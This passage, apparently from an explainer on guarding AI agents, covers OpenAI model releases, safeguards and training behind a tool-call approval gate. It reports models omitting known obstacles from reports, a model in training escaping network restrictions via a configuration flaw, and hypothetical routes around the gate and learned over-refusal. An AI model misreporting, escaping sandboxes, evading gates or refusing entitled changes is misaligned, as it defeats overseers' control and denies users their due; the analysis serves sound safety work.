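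OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. The system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both perform about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but are more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A gate on tool calls wouldn't catch those omissions.

The new version also needs different prompts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* says the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests telling the model to continue on reversible assumptions but to check before irreversible actions. A shop's refund agent may therefore stop in new places after an upgrade, while a gate that looks up the supervisor's approval works as before.

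Developers can also change the norms they train models to follow. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, now lets users explicitly override the principle of controlling side effects.

OpenAI doesn't rely on training alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes combining alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also concluded from that incident that a sandbox alone can't contain a highly capable model. In September, a model in training got past the network restrictions through a configuration flaw, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

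Most of these claims about adherence come from the company that sells the models. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, assess its models' alignment and safeguards on site, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

### Training with a gate in place

A gate's refusals could become training data. When the refund agent tries to pay too early and then asks for approval, the log contains a wrong call and a better one for the same situation. Training could make the better call more likely.

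The data would have gaps, because a gate records nothing when the agent skips a step or misleads a customer. It would also contain errors, such as the wrong refusals by Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate. A model trained on those refusals would learn to avoid changes that customers are entitled to.

Training behind a gate might also teach a model to rely on it. If the gate blocks a payment attempted without approval, and the agent then gets approval and pays, the final result is the same as if it had asked first. A reward R based only on that result gives the model no reason to ask first. Subtracting c for each refused call would give it a reason, because the run with the blocked payment would receive only R − c. But the penalty could also push the model towards another way of moving the money that the gate doesn't cover.

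A model that had learned to rely on the gate would look fine until the gate failed, for example because someone mistyped a hook path. A developer could test for this by running the agent in a simulation with the gate switched off and counting the forbidden calls.

These effects are still hypothetical here. Elkoussy and Perez's main experiments apply the gate to seven existing models and the training to an eighth. They don't show whether the trained model would still benefit from a gate, or how a model trained with a gate would behave without one.
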